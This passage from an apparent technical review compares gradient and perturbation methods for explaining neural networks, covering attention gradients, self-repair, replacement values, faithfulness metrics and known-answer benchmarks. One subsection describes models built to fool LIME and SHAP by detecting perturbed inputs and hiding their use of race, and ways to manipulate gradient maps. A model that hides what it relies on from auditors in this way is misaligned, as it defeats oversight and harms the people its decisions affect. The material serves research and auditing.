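The gradient fails here even though the softmax is not saturated. At a weight of 0.5, a weight responds to its own score as strongly as it ever can. But raising score sⱼ by a small amount also lowers every other weight. Weight aⱼ rises at the rate aⱼ(1 − aⱼ), and each other weight aₖ falls at the rate aⱼaₖ. Let gⱼ be the derivative of the output L with respect to weight aⱼ. Adding up the effects gives:

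∂L/∂sⱼ = aⱼ × Σₖ aₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

In the example, g is 1 for the first two positions, so their difference is 0. The third position has a weight of 0, so it adds nothing either. The gradient with respect to each of the first two scores is therefore exactly zero.

Real attention weights are never exactly zero, so Edin and colleagues prove a more general result. If every position with a weight above a small threshold ε has the same g, the gradient for those positions is at most:

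ε × aⱼ × Σ |gⱼ − gₖ|, over the positions with weights of ε or less

For example, with weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, the gradient with respect to the first score is 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0098. Ablating that score lowers the output by only 0.019, while ablating the first two together lowers it by 0.98. The softmax correction of Kramár and colleagues does not help when a patch changes one key, because it would correctly predict a small effect.

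Edin and colleagues instead approximate joint removal by changing only the backward pass. They recompute the softmax at a higher temperature, which makes the weights more even. At their chosen temperature of 2, the weights in the example become about 0.454, 0.454 and 0.092. Ignoring a constant factor for the temperature, the formula then gives about 0.042, roughly four times the original gradient. Their full method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), also treats the divisor in layer normalization as a constant and halves the gradient where the model multiplies two signals.

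To look for this redundancy in real models, they took the most important 1 per cent of attention weights and kept the cases where several positions had similar values of g. Ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the two separate ablations. They found such cases in every input, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. The counts depend on thresholds chosen for convenience, so they show that the problem is common but don't measure how much it distorts a typical explanation.

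### Joint effects and single effects

GIM does well at finding circuits. On the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, its average CPR was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the version of EAP-IG that mixes embeddings and 0.93 for plain EAP. CPR is higher for circuits that favour the right answer. On CMD, which measures how closely circuits match the full model, GIM did about as well as EAP-IG.

The attention change may account for only a small part of this improvement. Edin and colleagues removed each part of GIM in turn and tested how well the method still ranked input words, using comprehensiveness, which measures how far the prediction drops when the highest-ranked words are missing. These are the results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

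| Version of GIM | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Without the attention change | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Without the constant divisor | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Without the halving | 0.09 | 0.45 |

They did not repeat this comparison for circuits, where the attention change could matter more.

GIM does much worse at predicting the effects of single ablations. *When Attribution Patching Lies* compared it with plain attribution patching on 13 combinations of model and task, by their error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects. GIM was significantly worse on 12 of them. On GPT-2's name-completion task, its error was 54.71 per cent, compared with 18.07 per cent for attribution patching. The exception was GPT-2's year-completion task, where GIM reduced the error from 44.06 to 41.35 per cent.

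These results are compatible because they come from tests of different predictions. In the min(1, x₁ + x₂) example, a method that estimates joint removal might give each feature 0.5. Those scores are useful for building a circuit, since removing both features would reduce the output to 0. But they are wrong as predictions of single removals, because removing either feature alone has no effect. Halving can cause a similar error, as it does in RelP.

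A smaller test in the same paper favours GIM. On 20 prompts with Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4 to 2.6 per cent. This test seems to have averaged over many heads with small effects instead of the top five, since the percentages are much lower, and that may explain the different result.

Edin and colleagues say that the right target depends on the causal question. A change early in a model may alter many attention scores at once, which makes their joint effect relevant, but GIM assumes that every change alters many scores. A researcher therefore needs to decide whether to predict the effect of removing one component or a group before choosing a method, and then test a few of the method's predictions with real ablations of the same kind.

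### Self-repair after ablation

In self-repair, later parts of a model compensate when a component is missing. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this by comparing an attention head's direct effect with the effect of ablating it. The direct effect is the amount the head itself adds to the logit of the correct next token, without counting how later layers respond. Their measure is:

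self-repair = change in the correct logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit. If replacing its output removes that contribution but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of individual attention heads with outputs from unrelated text, using up to a million tokens per model. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the compensation was usually incomplete, so the correct token's logit still fell on average. For the same head, the compensation varied widely between tokens, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. For one head in Pythia-410M, the direct effect did not clearly correlate with the effect of ablation.

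Some of this compensation is a side effect of layer normalization. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides it by a smaller number and all the remaining contributions grow. Let r be the old divisor divided by the new one:

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in direct effect

With an original logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 from the head and r = 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2 per cent change in the divisor hides more than half of the head's direct effect. If r is 1.05, the logit rises by about 0.23, even though the head's direct effect was to increase it. Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit in this way. They estimate that layer normalization offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this figure rough.

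Self-repair can also come from neurons that normally oppose a head, because removing the head removes their opposition. As with the cancelling effects described earlier, the small total effect is correct, and it misleads only if a researcher mistakes it for the size of the head's own contribution.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) finds similar compensation in Pythia, OPT and Llama models. In Pythia-410M, removing ten retrieval heads one after another also weakened the heads that normally suppress the copied answer. By the tenth removal, almost none of that suppression remained, so weakening it further could compensate for little more.

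Researchers can check for self-repair by rerunning the ablation with the later components and the normalization divisor fixed at their original values. The difference from the ordinary ablation shows how much the rest of the model compensated. Rushing and Nanda note that incomplete self-repair often does little harm when the goal is only to find important components, because a few have much larger effects than the rest. It matters more when judging borderline components or estimating effect sizes.

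### Finding the backups

Removing a component can hide almost all of its effect if other components compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-2 Small on the name-completion task, where three attention heads help write the right name to the output. The logit margin between the right and wrong names was 2.57, and removing all three heads lowered it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

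Their method, CoAx, ablates each candidate head once in the intact model and once with the three main heads already missing:

score = size of effect with main heads missing − size of effect in intact model

An inactive backup head has little effect in the intact model but a large effect once the main heads are removed, whereas an irrelevant head has little effect in either case. Gong and colleagues prove that the two can have identical activations, gradients and single-ablation effects, so no score based only on these can always tell them apart.

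CoAx ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for single ablation and 67 per cent for the best gradient score from the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not make the backups stand out, so the result depended on removing the right heads.

CoAx needs only intervention access and about two runs per candidate, but the researcher must already know which main components to remove. A gradient version that makes the same before-and-after comparison also reached 94 per cent, which suggests that testing the model in both states matters more than the choice between gradients and ablations.

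### Choosing a replacement value

The effect of removing a feature also depends on the value that replaces it. Suppose a health-risk score is 0.02 × blood pressure + 0.1 × cigarettes per day, and a patient has a blood pressure of 130 and smokes ten cigarettes a day.

| Replacement values | Effect of blood pressure | Effect of smoking | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for both | 2.6 | 1.0 | Blood pressure |
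| Average patient: 120 and 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Smoking |
| Another patient: 150 and 0 | −0.4 | 1.0 | Smoking |

The model is linear, so gradient methods that use the same baselines would give the same scores. An average patient is a reasonable baseline for explaining why this patient's risk is unusual. Zero is a meaningful baseline for smoking but not for blood pressure.

Covering part of an image with a black or grey square can create artificial edges. A classifier may still recognise a blurred patch of sky as sky, so blurring can understate how much the output depends on that patch. Resampling replaces the original value with one from another real example, but a single draw may happen to strengthen the original evidence. Averaging over several draws reduces this risk.

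In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) describe two ways a replacement can harm a model's performance. Deletion removes information about the current input, which is the effect an ablation is supposed to measure. Spoofing inserts false information, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or behave in a way it never did in training.

For example, suppose an activation is 9 on half of all prompts and 11 on the other half, and the model simply outputs it.

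| Replacement | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Zero | 101 |
| Random value from another prompt | 2 |
| Average, 10 | 1 |

None of these replacements contains information about the current prompt, so they all delete the same information. Replacing with zero causes a much larger error because it gives the model a value far outside its normal range.

Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage:

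a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between the ablated and original outputs

In the example, a* equals the average, 10. In a real network, the best constant can differ from the average, and the software searches for it by gradient descent. No other replacement independent of the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant, so Li and Janson attribute any extra loss from other replacements to spoofing.

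They compared the methods on attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 Small on the name-completion task. They also patched in activations from matched prompts with different names, which should disturb the rest of the computation less.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with matched patches | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's loss (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Average | 0.825 | 33.0% |
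| Resampled | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

For a typical component, most of the measured damage from zero ablation therefore came from the replacement value. The rank correlations also show that the choice of value changed which components looked important.

The constant used in optimal ablation depends on the prompts used to find it. If nearly all of them have the same answer, a constant that favours this answer does little damage and can make an important component look unnecessary. Finding the constant also requires gradients in practice. A researcher who can intervene on the model but can't compute gradients can instead compare zero, average and resampled values, and treat any ranking of components that changes between them as uncertain.

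### Replacement values as doses

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that uncontrolled replacement values make self-repair look more irregular than it is. They paired true statements with false ones and measured how much of a neuron's true-or-false signal remained after a replacement. If the neuron's activation is a on one prompt and a′ on its partner, the dose of a replacement value v is:

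λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2

A dose of 1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. The dose that zero ablation gives depends on the two activations. If they are 3 and −1, replacing 3 with zero gives a dose of −0.5, which partly reverses the signal. If they are 1 and −3, replacing 1 with zero gives a dose of 0.5, which leaves half the signal in place.

Now suppose a later neuron always contributes −λ to the output. Its contribution is −1 before the ablation and, after it, 0.5 for the first pair and −0.5 for the second. The neuron seems to compensate by 1.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, although it follows the same rule in both.

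Ahmad and colleagues found approximately linear responses of this kind for 68 of the 81 later directions they tested in four language models. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the effects of two intermediate doses fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. Most of these directions already opposed the signal before ablation, so removing the signal reduced their opposition instead of activating a dormant backup.

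This is good evidence that the size of the change matters, but the experiments used one kind of true-or-false task and directions linked to words for truth and falsehood. Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on ordinary text and doubted that it has a single explanation. The new results do not show that the same rule explains all the variation Rushing and Nanda found. Repeating an ablation at several strengths would show whether the rule applies in a particular case.

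### Off-distribution inputs

Replacing one feature's value can create an input unlike anything in the model's training data, even when the new value is common. For example, a blood pressure of 120 is ordinary, but it may be impossible given the patient's other readings.

One remedy is to draw the replacement from values that are plausible given the other features. Li and Janson cite earlier methods that redraw a pixel based on the surrounding patch or use a generative model to fill in a missing region. These replacements look more realistic, but they can hide which features a model uses.

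Suppose a weather model receives the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit but uses only the Celsius value. For a reading of 20 °C and 68 °F, the only realistic replacement for the Celsius value is 20, so the output does not change and Celsius gets a score of zero. Drawing the Celsius value independently of the Fahrenheit one creates an impossible record, but it shows that the model uses Celsius. Realistic replacements are therefore better for learning what information a feature adds to the others, while independent ones can be better for finding which inputs the model uses.

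The problem is harder to avoid inside a network. Li and Janson point out that other neurons in a layer often determine a neuron's value almost completely, so changing one neuron nearly always creates an unfamiliar combination. They consider this harmless if the later layers treat the new value much like the original. Training a model with randomly missing components can teach it to treat zero as neutral, but it also changes the model and encourages redundancy.

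Researchers can test whether perturbed inputs are unusual by training a separate classifier to distinguish them from real ones. If the classifier succeeds easily, the explained model could also respond differently to the perturbed inputs. The test does not prove that the model does, so it helps to repeat the explanation with more realistic replacements and see whether the ranking changes.

### Models designed to mislead explanations

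A developer can exploit this difference. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) targeted two popular explanation methods that query a model on many perturbed inputs. LIME fits a simple model to the outputs, and SHAP estimates Shapley values.

Slack and colleagues built a deceptive model that used a sensitive feature, such as race, to make decisions about real people. They also trained a detector to recognise perturbed records, and when it identified one, the model switched to an unrelated feature. Perturbation explanations could therefore point to the unrelated feature instead of the sensitive one.

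Running more queries of the same kind does not help, because the model detects those too. An auditor can compare decisions on real records from people who differ in race but are otherwise similar. If the decisions differ but the explanation gives race no importance, the explanation is suspect. Developers can also manipulate gradient maps, for example by adding a ripple to the model's function that greatly changes the gradients but barely affects the outputs.

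## Measuring which explanation is more faithful

When a gradient explanation and a perturbation explanation disagree, one test is to remove the features that each ranks highest and see which removal changes the output more. This test can favour occlusion by construction, because occlusion also scores features by removing them.

Adding a third feature to the redundant pair from the previous section gives f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.4x₃. With all three features at 1 and a baseline of zero, the output is 1.4.

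| Feature | Gradient | Occlusion | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x₃ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Suppose a test removes only the top-ranked feature of each explanation. Occlusion ranks x₃ highest, and removing it lowers the output by 0.4. Integrated Gradients ranks x₁ or x₂ highest, and removing either one does not change the output. If the test uses the same baseline and output as Occlusion, no other method can do better than Occlusion on any model, because Occlusion's scores are the drops that the test measures.

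If the test removes the top two features, the result reverses. Removing x₁ and x₂ lowers the output by 1, while removing x₃ and either of the others lowers it by only 0.4. Which explanation scores as more faithful therefore depends on how many features the tester removes.

Researchers have proposed many other tests. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 362 publications and sorted their evaluation methods into 41 groups, but found no consensus on which to use.

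### Deletion and insertion

Deletion and insertion scores reduce occlusion's advantage because they evaluate the whole feature ranking instead of only the top feature. In the example, Integrated Gradients scores better than occlusion on both tests, with a lower deletion area (0.83 versus 0.90) and a higher insertion area (0.90 versus 0.83).

Gradient methods also score best on both tests with real photographs. Kowsar and colleagues compared 11 methods on ResNet-50, including occlusion with patches of 10 by 10 pixels. Guided Integrated Gradients, in the table below, adapts its integration path to avoid noisy gradients.

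| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.083 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.320 | 0.055 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.279 | 0.038 |
| Occlusion | 0.248 | 0.073 |
| Plain gradient | 0.187 | 0.086 |

Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of all 11 methods and the worst deletion score. The shape of its maps probably explains much of this. Grad-CAM highlights one connected region, and revealing that region first gives the classifier a recognisable object. Guided Integrated Gradients produces finer maps that highlight scattered pixels, and deleting these quickly damages the whole image, whether or not they contained the main evidence.

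Occlusion did better on some medical images. It had the lowest deletion score of all the methods on two of three sets of organ scans, at 0.151 and 0.227, compared with 0.155 and 0.237 for Guided Integrated Gradients. These leads are tiny compared with the variation between images, and occlusion should have an advantage on a deletion test.

Both scores usually track the output for a single class, which may not match the user's question. Suppose fur adds 3 to a classifier's logits for both "husky" and "shih-tzu", while ear shape adds 1 to "husky" only. Deleting the fur lowers the husky logit by 3 but leaves the gap between the breeds unchanged. Deleting the ears lowers both the husky logit and the gap by 1. So fur is the right answer to "Why husky?", and ear shape is the right answer to "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) argues that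 existing metrics mostly test answers to the first kind of question and neglect comparisons between classes.

### Changing what replaces the deleted features

The tester also has to put something in place of each deleted feature. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, measured how much this choice affects the results on images, audio and EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They compared three replacements:

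- Zeros.
- Values interpolated from neighbouring features.
- Values from an adversarial copy of the input, which they made by taking ten gradient steps that increase the classifier's error. They limited the size of the changes but made them large enough that replacing every feature reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing.

For each explanation, they masked the highest-ranked features first and recorded the accuracy, then started again with the lowest-ranked features. They scored the explanation by the separation between the two curves:

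separation = average of (accuracy with lowest-ranked masked − accuracy with highest-ranked masked) / (original accuracy − accuracy with everything masked)

Suppose accuracy starts at 90 per cent and falls to 10 per cent when every feature is masked. If accuracy is 30 per cent with the top-ranked fifth of the features masked and 80 per cent with the bottom fifth masked, the separation at that point is the 50-point gap divided by the 80-point total fall, or 0.625. A random ranking should have a separation of about zero.

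They also reported a one-sided score that uses only the curve for the highest-ranked features. It divides the drop in accuracy by the same denominator, giving 60/80, or 0.75, in this example. The table shows their averages for three image datasets and three classifiers.

| Replacement | Grad-CAM, one-sided | Random map, one-sided | Grad-CAM, separation | Random map, separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
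| Zeros | 0.762 | 0.763 | 0.555 | −0.001 |
| Interpolated | 0.800 | 0.535 | 0.596 | 0.022 |
| Adversarial | 0.724 | 0.527 | 0.533 | 0.000 |

When masked pixels were set to zero, a random map did as well as Grad-CAM on the one-sided score. Scattered black pixels damage a photograph wherever they fall, so accuracy drops quickly for any ranking whose top pixels are scattered. Masking in both orders, highest-ranked first and lowest-ranked first, largely cancels this effect because the damage lowers both accuracy curves. A deletion score is therefore hard to interpret without a random map's score for comparison.

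The replacement also changed which explanation method came out best.

| Data | Zeros | Interpolated | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad-CAM++ |
| Audio waveforms | Integrated Gradients, absolute | Integrated Gradients, absolute | Gradient, absolute |
| Audio spectrograms | SmoothGrad | Gradient | SmoothGrad, absolute |
| EEG channels | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad, squared |
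| EEG over time | Integrated Gradients | Gradient times input, absolute | SmoothGrad, squared |
| EEG frequencies | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad | Gradient |

On every kind of data, the explanation method that scored best with adversarial values was different from the one that scored best with the other two replacements. This means little for images, where SmoothGrad-CAM++ had a separation of 0.538 and Grad-CAM had 0.533, with standard deviations of about 0.1. The difference was much larger for spectrograms, which show how the strength of each sound frequency changes over time. There, the signed gradient had a separation of 0.657 with interpolated values but 0.003 with adversarial ones, about the same as a random map.

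Hsieh and colleagues conclude that adversarial values reduce the bias from masking, because random maps scored closest to zero with them. However, this replacement has a bias of its own. The adversarial copy moves each feature in the direction that increases the error. If every feature can move by up to ε, replacing feature i increases the error by roughly:

ε × |∂(error)/∂xᵢ|

When each feature changes by the same small amount, ranking features by their effect on the output gives the same order as ranking them by absolute gradient. Larger changes can give a different order, as with f = 3x₁ + x₂ at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10, where a lower output means a larger error. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 10, so a method that ranks x₂ first scores better. Lowering each feature by 0.1 instead reduces the output by 0.3 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂, so the gradient's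 ranking, which puts x₁ first, scores better.

Adversarial values therefore favour absolute gradients, much as zeros favour occlusion with a zero baseline. Absolute or squared gradients won on four of the six kinds of data. A random map cannot reveal this bias, because its ranking is unrelated to the gradient.

Another check is whether masking the highest-ranked features and masking the lowest-ranked ones put the explanation methods in the same order. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two orders was −0.62 when zeros replaced the masked features, 0.76 with interpolated values and 0.49 with adversarial ones. With zeros, the methods that seemed best in one direction tended to seem worst in the other. Adversarial values gave the highest correlation in 30 of the 48 combinations of data and model. But Hsieh and colleagues point out that a test can be consistent and still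 biased, for example if interpolation leaves some of the evidence in place.

### Correlation over random subsets

Subset-correlation scores, such as μFidelity, do not depend on removing features in one particular order. If eᵢ is the explanation's score for feature i and S is a random set of features, the formula is:

score = correlation of Σ eᵢ over S with f(x) − f(x with S replaced), over many sets S

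The size of the feature sets tested can determine which explanation scores as more faithful. For f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.4x₃, testing every set of one or two features gives these correlations.

| Features removed together | Occlusion | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |

Occlusion perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one input. Among the three pairs, however, it gives x₁ and x₂ the lowest total, 0, although removing both causes the largest drop. Integrated Gradients makes the opposite mistake. Repeating the test with several set sizes shows whether an explanation is better at only one size. For images, the smoothness of the map also matters, since grainy random maps scored higher than smooth ones in the ResNet50 comparison by Muzellec and colleagues.

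A correlation also ignores the size of the scores, so multiplying them all by 1,000 doesn't change it. Infidelity, the squared gap between predicted and actual changes, accounts for size. Kowsar and colleagues report that on ResNet-50, SmoothGrad had the best infidelity at 0.075 and occlusion the worst at 0.090, but the standard deviations were much larger than this difference, at about 0.17 to 0.19.

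They also rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before computing the scores. This turns attributions of −2, 0 and 4 into 0, 0.33 and 1, so a pixel that lowered the output now appears to have no effect. Rescaling keeps the order of the pixels but removes the sizes and signs that infidelity is meant to test.

### Retraining after removal

Removing half the pixels from a photograph may lower a classifier's accuracy even if those pixels were unimportant, because the classifier has never seen such an image. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) tried to separate this effect from the loss of useful information by retraining. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels of every training and test image with the average colour, trained a new ResNet-50 on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. If the ranking is good, the replaced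 pixels should contain the useful information, and the new network should have low accuracy.

With 90 per cent of the pixels removed at random, the retrained network still classified about 64 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with about 77 per cent for a network trained on intact photographs. The plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking of the pixels. Two variants of SmoothGrad did much better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients over those copies.

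These results are now several years old, and the comparison did not include occlusion or random masking. Because it retrains the model, it also tests the data more than the original model. For example, the weather model receives the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit but uses only Celsius. If the tester removes Celsius and retrains the model, the new model learns to use Fahrenheit and is just as accurate. Celsius then appears unimportant, although the original model depended on it entirely.

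Deleting pixels can also leave information behind. If an explanation marks the outline of each bird, the blank region has the shape of a bird, and the retrained network can learn to recognise that shape, which makes a good explanation look bad. Retraining also takes a lot of compute, because every method needs a new network for each fraction of pixels removed.

### Models and data with a known answer

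Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a strange heat map can mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the model relies on something strange. Researchers can tell which is true if they control what the model depends on, because they then know what a correct explanation should show.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) came close to this for images with *FunnyBirds*, a set of computer-generated images of birds from 50 invented species. Each bird has a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail, and the software can render the same scene without any one of these parts, so that the background appears in its place instead of a grey square. One test compares the importance an explanation gives each part with the drop in the network's output when the software removes that part.

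This makes removal more realistic, but the single-part test is still a form of occlusion, so an explanation that removed the same parts with the same software would get a perfect score. Ordinary patch occlusion is not guaranteed a perfect score, because it uses a different replacement and its patches do not follow the outlines of the parts.

*"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"* (Bastings, Ebert et al., 2022) tests explanations of text models by adding made-up words to training examples so that these words determine the label. Some shortcuts were a single word, and others were two words in a particular order. The researchers trained BERT and a recurrent network on this data, then checked whether each explanation ranked the planted words first. Some popular versions of the explanation methods did badly even on the simplest shortcuts, and the researchers recommend repeating the test for each new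 combination of task and model.

A planted word is a reliable answer only if the model uses it. A simple check is to swap the word for the one that indicates the opposite label, which should change the prediction if the model uses the word. Setting a model's weights by hand gives researchers more control.

### Hand-built networks for molecules

*WOMBAT* contains 14 networks whose weights the researchers set by hand. Each network detects one motif, a particular arrangement of atoms and bonds, in real molecules. Each network's validation set included more than five million molecules without its motif, and none of the networks made a mistake. The researchers therefore know the correct explanation, which is that only the atoms in the motif matter.

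The benchmark scores an explanation by the chance that it ranks a random motif atom above a random atom outside the motif. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The researchers built two versions of each network with the same decision rule. One outputs the strength of the best match in the molecule, and the other's output stops rising at 1 once it has found a match.

| Method | Best match | Capped at 1 |
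|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |

The capped output is saturated at the input, so its slope there is flat and the plain gradient does no better than guessing. With the other output, the plain gradient's main weakness is that it reaches only the strongest-matching copy of the motif when a molecule contains several.

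Shapley value sampling estimates Shapley values from a random sample of feature orderings. It only needs to query the model, and it scored almost the same on both versions. SubgraphX, which searches for an important group of connected atoms, did worse than Shapley sampling. The paper also counts GNNExplainer and PGExplainer as perturbation methods, and both scored close to guessing. They use gradient-based training to learn which atoms or bonds to keep, so their poor scores are not evidence against methods that only query the model.

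Shapley sampling made many small errors that its average does not show. On the largest motif, with the capped output, it ranked the atoms perfectly in only 3 of 22 molecules, while Integrated Gradients did so in all 22. More samples improved its results, so sampling error caused at least part of the problem. It was also so slow that the researchers tested it on at most 100 molecules per motif, compared with up to 10,000 for the gradient methods.

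The benchmark does not include plain occlusion, but we can work out how it would score atoms when the output is capped. If a molecule contains one copy of the motif, removing an atom that the motif requires takes the output from 1 to 0, and removing any other atom changes nothing. If the molecule contains two separate copies, removing any single atom leaves at least one copy intact, so the output stays at 1 and every atom scores zero.

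Removal tests of whole explanations can also mislead when a molecule has two separate copies of a motif. Suppose the motif has three atoms, and an explanation names all three atoms of one copy and one atom of the other. Keeping only these four atoms leaves the output at 1, and removing them takes it to 0. The explanation passes both tests although it misses two of the six correct atoms.

### How a gradient spike credits the wrong atom

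Integrated Gradients failed on three of the 14 motifs with the capped output. One of these motifs requires a nitrogen atom bonded to three particular carbons. In one molecule, the nitrogen was also bonded to a fourth carbon, which is not part of the motif, and Integrated Gradients gave that carbon a higher score than two of the motif's atoms.

The error comes from a unit that checks whether the nitrogen has four carbon neighbours. Each carbon sends it a message that is the product of three inputs, one each for the carbon, the nitrogen and the bond between them. Integrated Gradients scales all the inputs by α, so each message becomes α³ and the unit's output is:

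ReLU(4α³ − 3)

This is zero until α reaches about 0.91, after which the unit's slope with respect to each carbon is α². Adding up these slopes to α = 1 gives each carbon a score of 1/12, so for this unit alone, the extra carbon gets as much credit as each of the three in the motif. Later layers have thresholds too, so in the full network the extra carbon's gradient stays at zero until α is about 0.96 and then jumps, peaking near 0.98.

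Removing the extra carbon does not change the network's output, because the network has a separate route for nitrogens with three carbons. But when the researchers weakened this carbon gradually and left the rest of the molecule unchanged, the output fell to 0 and then returned to 1. The fall and the rise cancel, which matches the zero effect of removing the carbon. Integrated Gradients changes all the inputs together, so its path includes the rise without an equal fall.

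Errors of this kind were fairly common for that motif. Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in 964 of 1,137 molecules, or 85 per cent. Shapley sampling did so in 60 of the 100 it was tested on. With the default settings for Integrated Gradients and the chosen number of samples, Shapley sampling was therefore not a better choice for this motif.

The researchers then deliberately made the problem worse by rebuilding the network for a simple three-atom motif with six layers instead of one, adding steps that pass information between neighbouring atoms without changing the decision. The share of molecules that Integrated Gradients ranked perfectly fell from 100 per cent to 7.6 per cent. The two networks agree on real molecules but differ on the partly scaled ones along the path Integrated Gradients uses, so this result is consistent with the proof that the method gives identical functions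 identical scores.

### When removal does not remove anything

Perturbation methods had a different problem on another hand-built network, which used a more conventional type of layer. This network detected both a fluorine atom bonded to another atom and an oxygen atom double-bonded to carbon.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.788 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.708 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.708 |
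| SubgraphX | 0.656 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.649 |

The network represents oxygen as a list of zeros. Setting the oxygen's input features to zero therefore changes nothing, so Shapley sampling gives the oxygen no credit. Integrated Gradients fails for the same reason. Removing the bond would lower the output, but the methods were scoring the atoms' features, not the bonds.

The plain gradient did best partly by accident. Its value is zero for the oxygen input itself but nonzero for the inputs that would mark the same atom as a different element, and the benchmark adds these values together. Even so, the gradient ranked the atoms perfectly in only 3 of 9,999 molecules.

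*WOMBAT* warns against using its scores as a ranking. Hand-built networks show that a failure is possible and make its cause easy to trace, but they do not show how common it is in trained networks.

### Which results hold up across tests

The table compares the best gradient method in each test with the best perturbation method that does not need gradients. In the image tests by Hsieh and colleagues, the only such perturbation method is Score-CAM, which masks the image with patterns taken from the network's feature maps and weights each pattern by the resulting output.

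| Study | Model | Test | Best gradient method | Best perturbation method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kowsar and colleagues | ResNet-50, photographs | Insertion | Grad-CAM, 0.630 | Occlusion, 0.248 |
| Kowsar and colleagues | ResNet-50, photographs | Deletion (lower is better) | Guided Integrated Gradients, 0.038 | Occlusion, 0.073 |
| Kowsar and colleagues | ResNet-50, one set of organ scans | Deletion (lower is better) | Guided Integrated Gradients, 0.155 | Occlusion, 0.151 |
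| Hsieh and colleagues | Three image classifiers | Separation, zeros | Grad-CAM, 0.555 | Score-CAM, 0.535 |
| Hsieh and colleagues | Three image classifiers | Separation, interpolated | Grad-CAM, 0.596 | Score-CAM, 0.569 |
| Hsieh and colleagues | Three image classifiers | Separation, adversarial | SmoothGrad-CAM++, 0.538 | Score-CAM, 0.522 |
| *WOMBAT* | 14 networks, best match | Known motif | Plain gradient, 0.972 | Shapley sampling, 0.987 |
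| *WOMBAT* | 14 networks, capped at 1 | Known motif | Integrated Gradients, 0.999 | Shapley sampling, 0.989 |
| *WOMBAT* | Network with conventional layers | Known motif | Plain gradient, 0.788 | SubgraphX, 0.656 |

Occlusion's lead on organ scans is small and comes from a test that works the same way as occlusion. RISE's lead on ResNet50 in the comparison by Muzellec and colleagues has a similar weakness. The table has no known-answer results for RISE or image occlusion, so both leads still need to be confirmed by a different kind of test.

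Shapley sampling has better support. The known-motif test compares its scores with the motif without removing any atoms, yet it still scored about 0.99 with both types of output. The plain gradient scored almost as high with one type but no better than guessing with the other. This is good evidence that averaging over many removals avoids the saturation that makes a single gradient unreliable. It does not show that perturbation is better than every gradient method, because Integrated Gradients did slightly better than Shapley sampling on the capped networks.

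Gradient methods also beat occlusion on photographs in tests that seemed likely to favour occlusion. The size of Grad-CAM's lead on insertion depends partly on the shape of its maps, but these results are still strong evidence against assuming that a map is more faithful just because it was made by removing patches.

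## Choosing between gradients, queries and both

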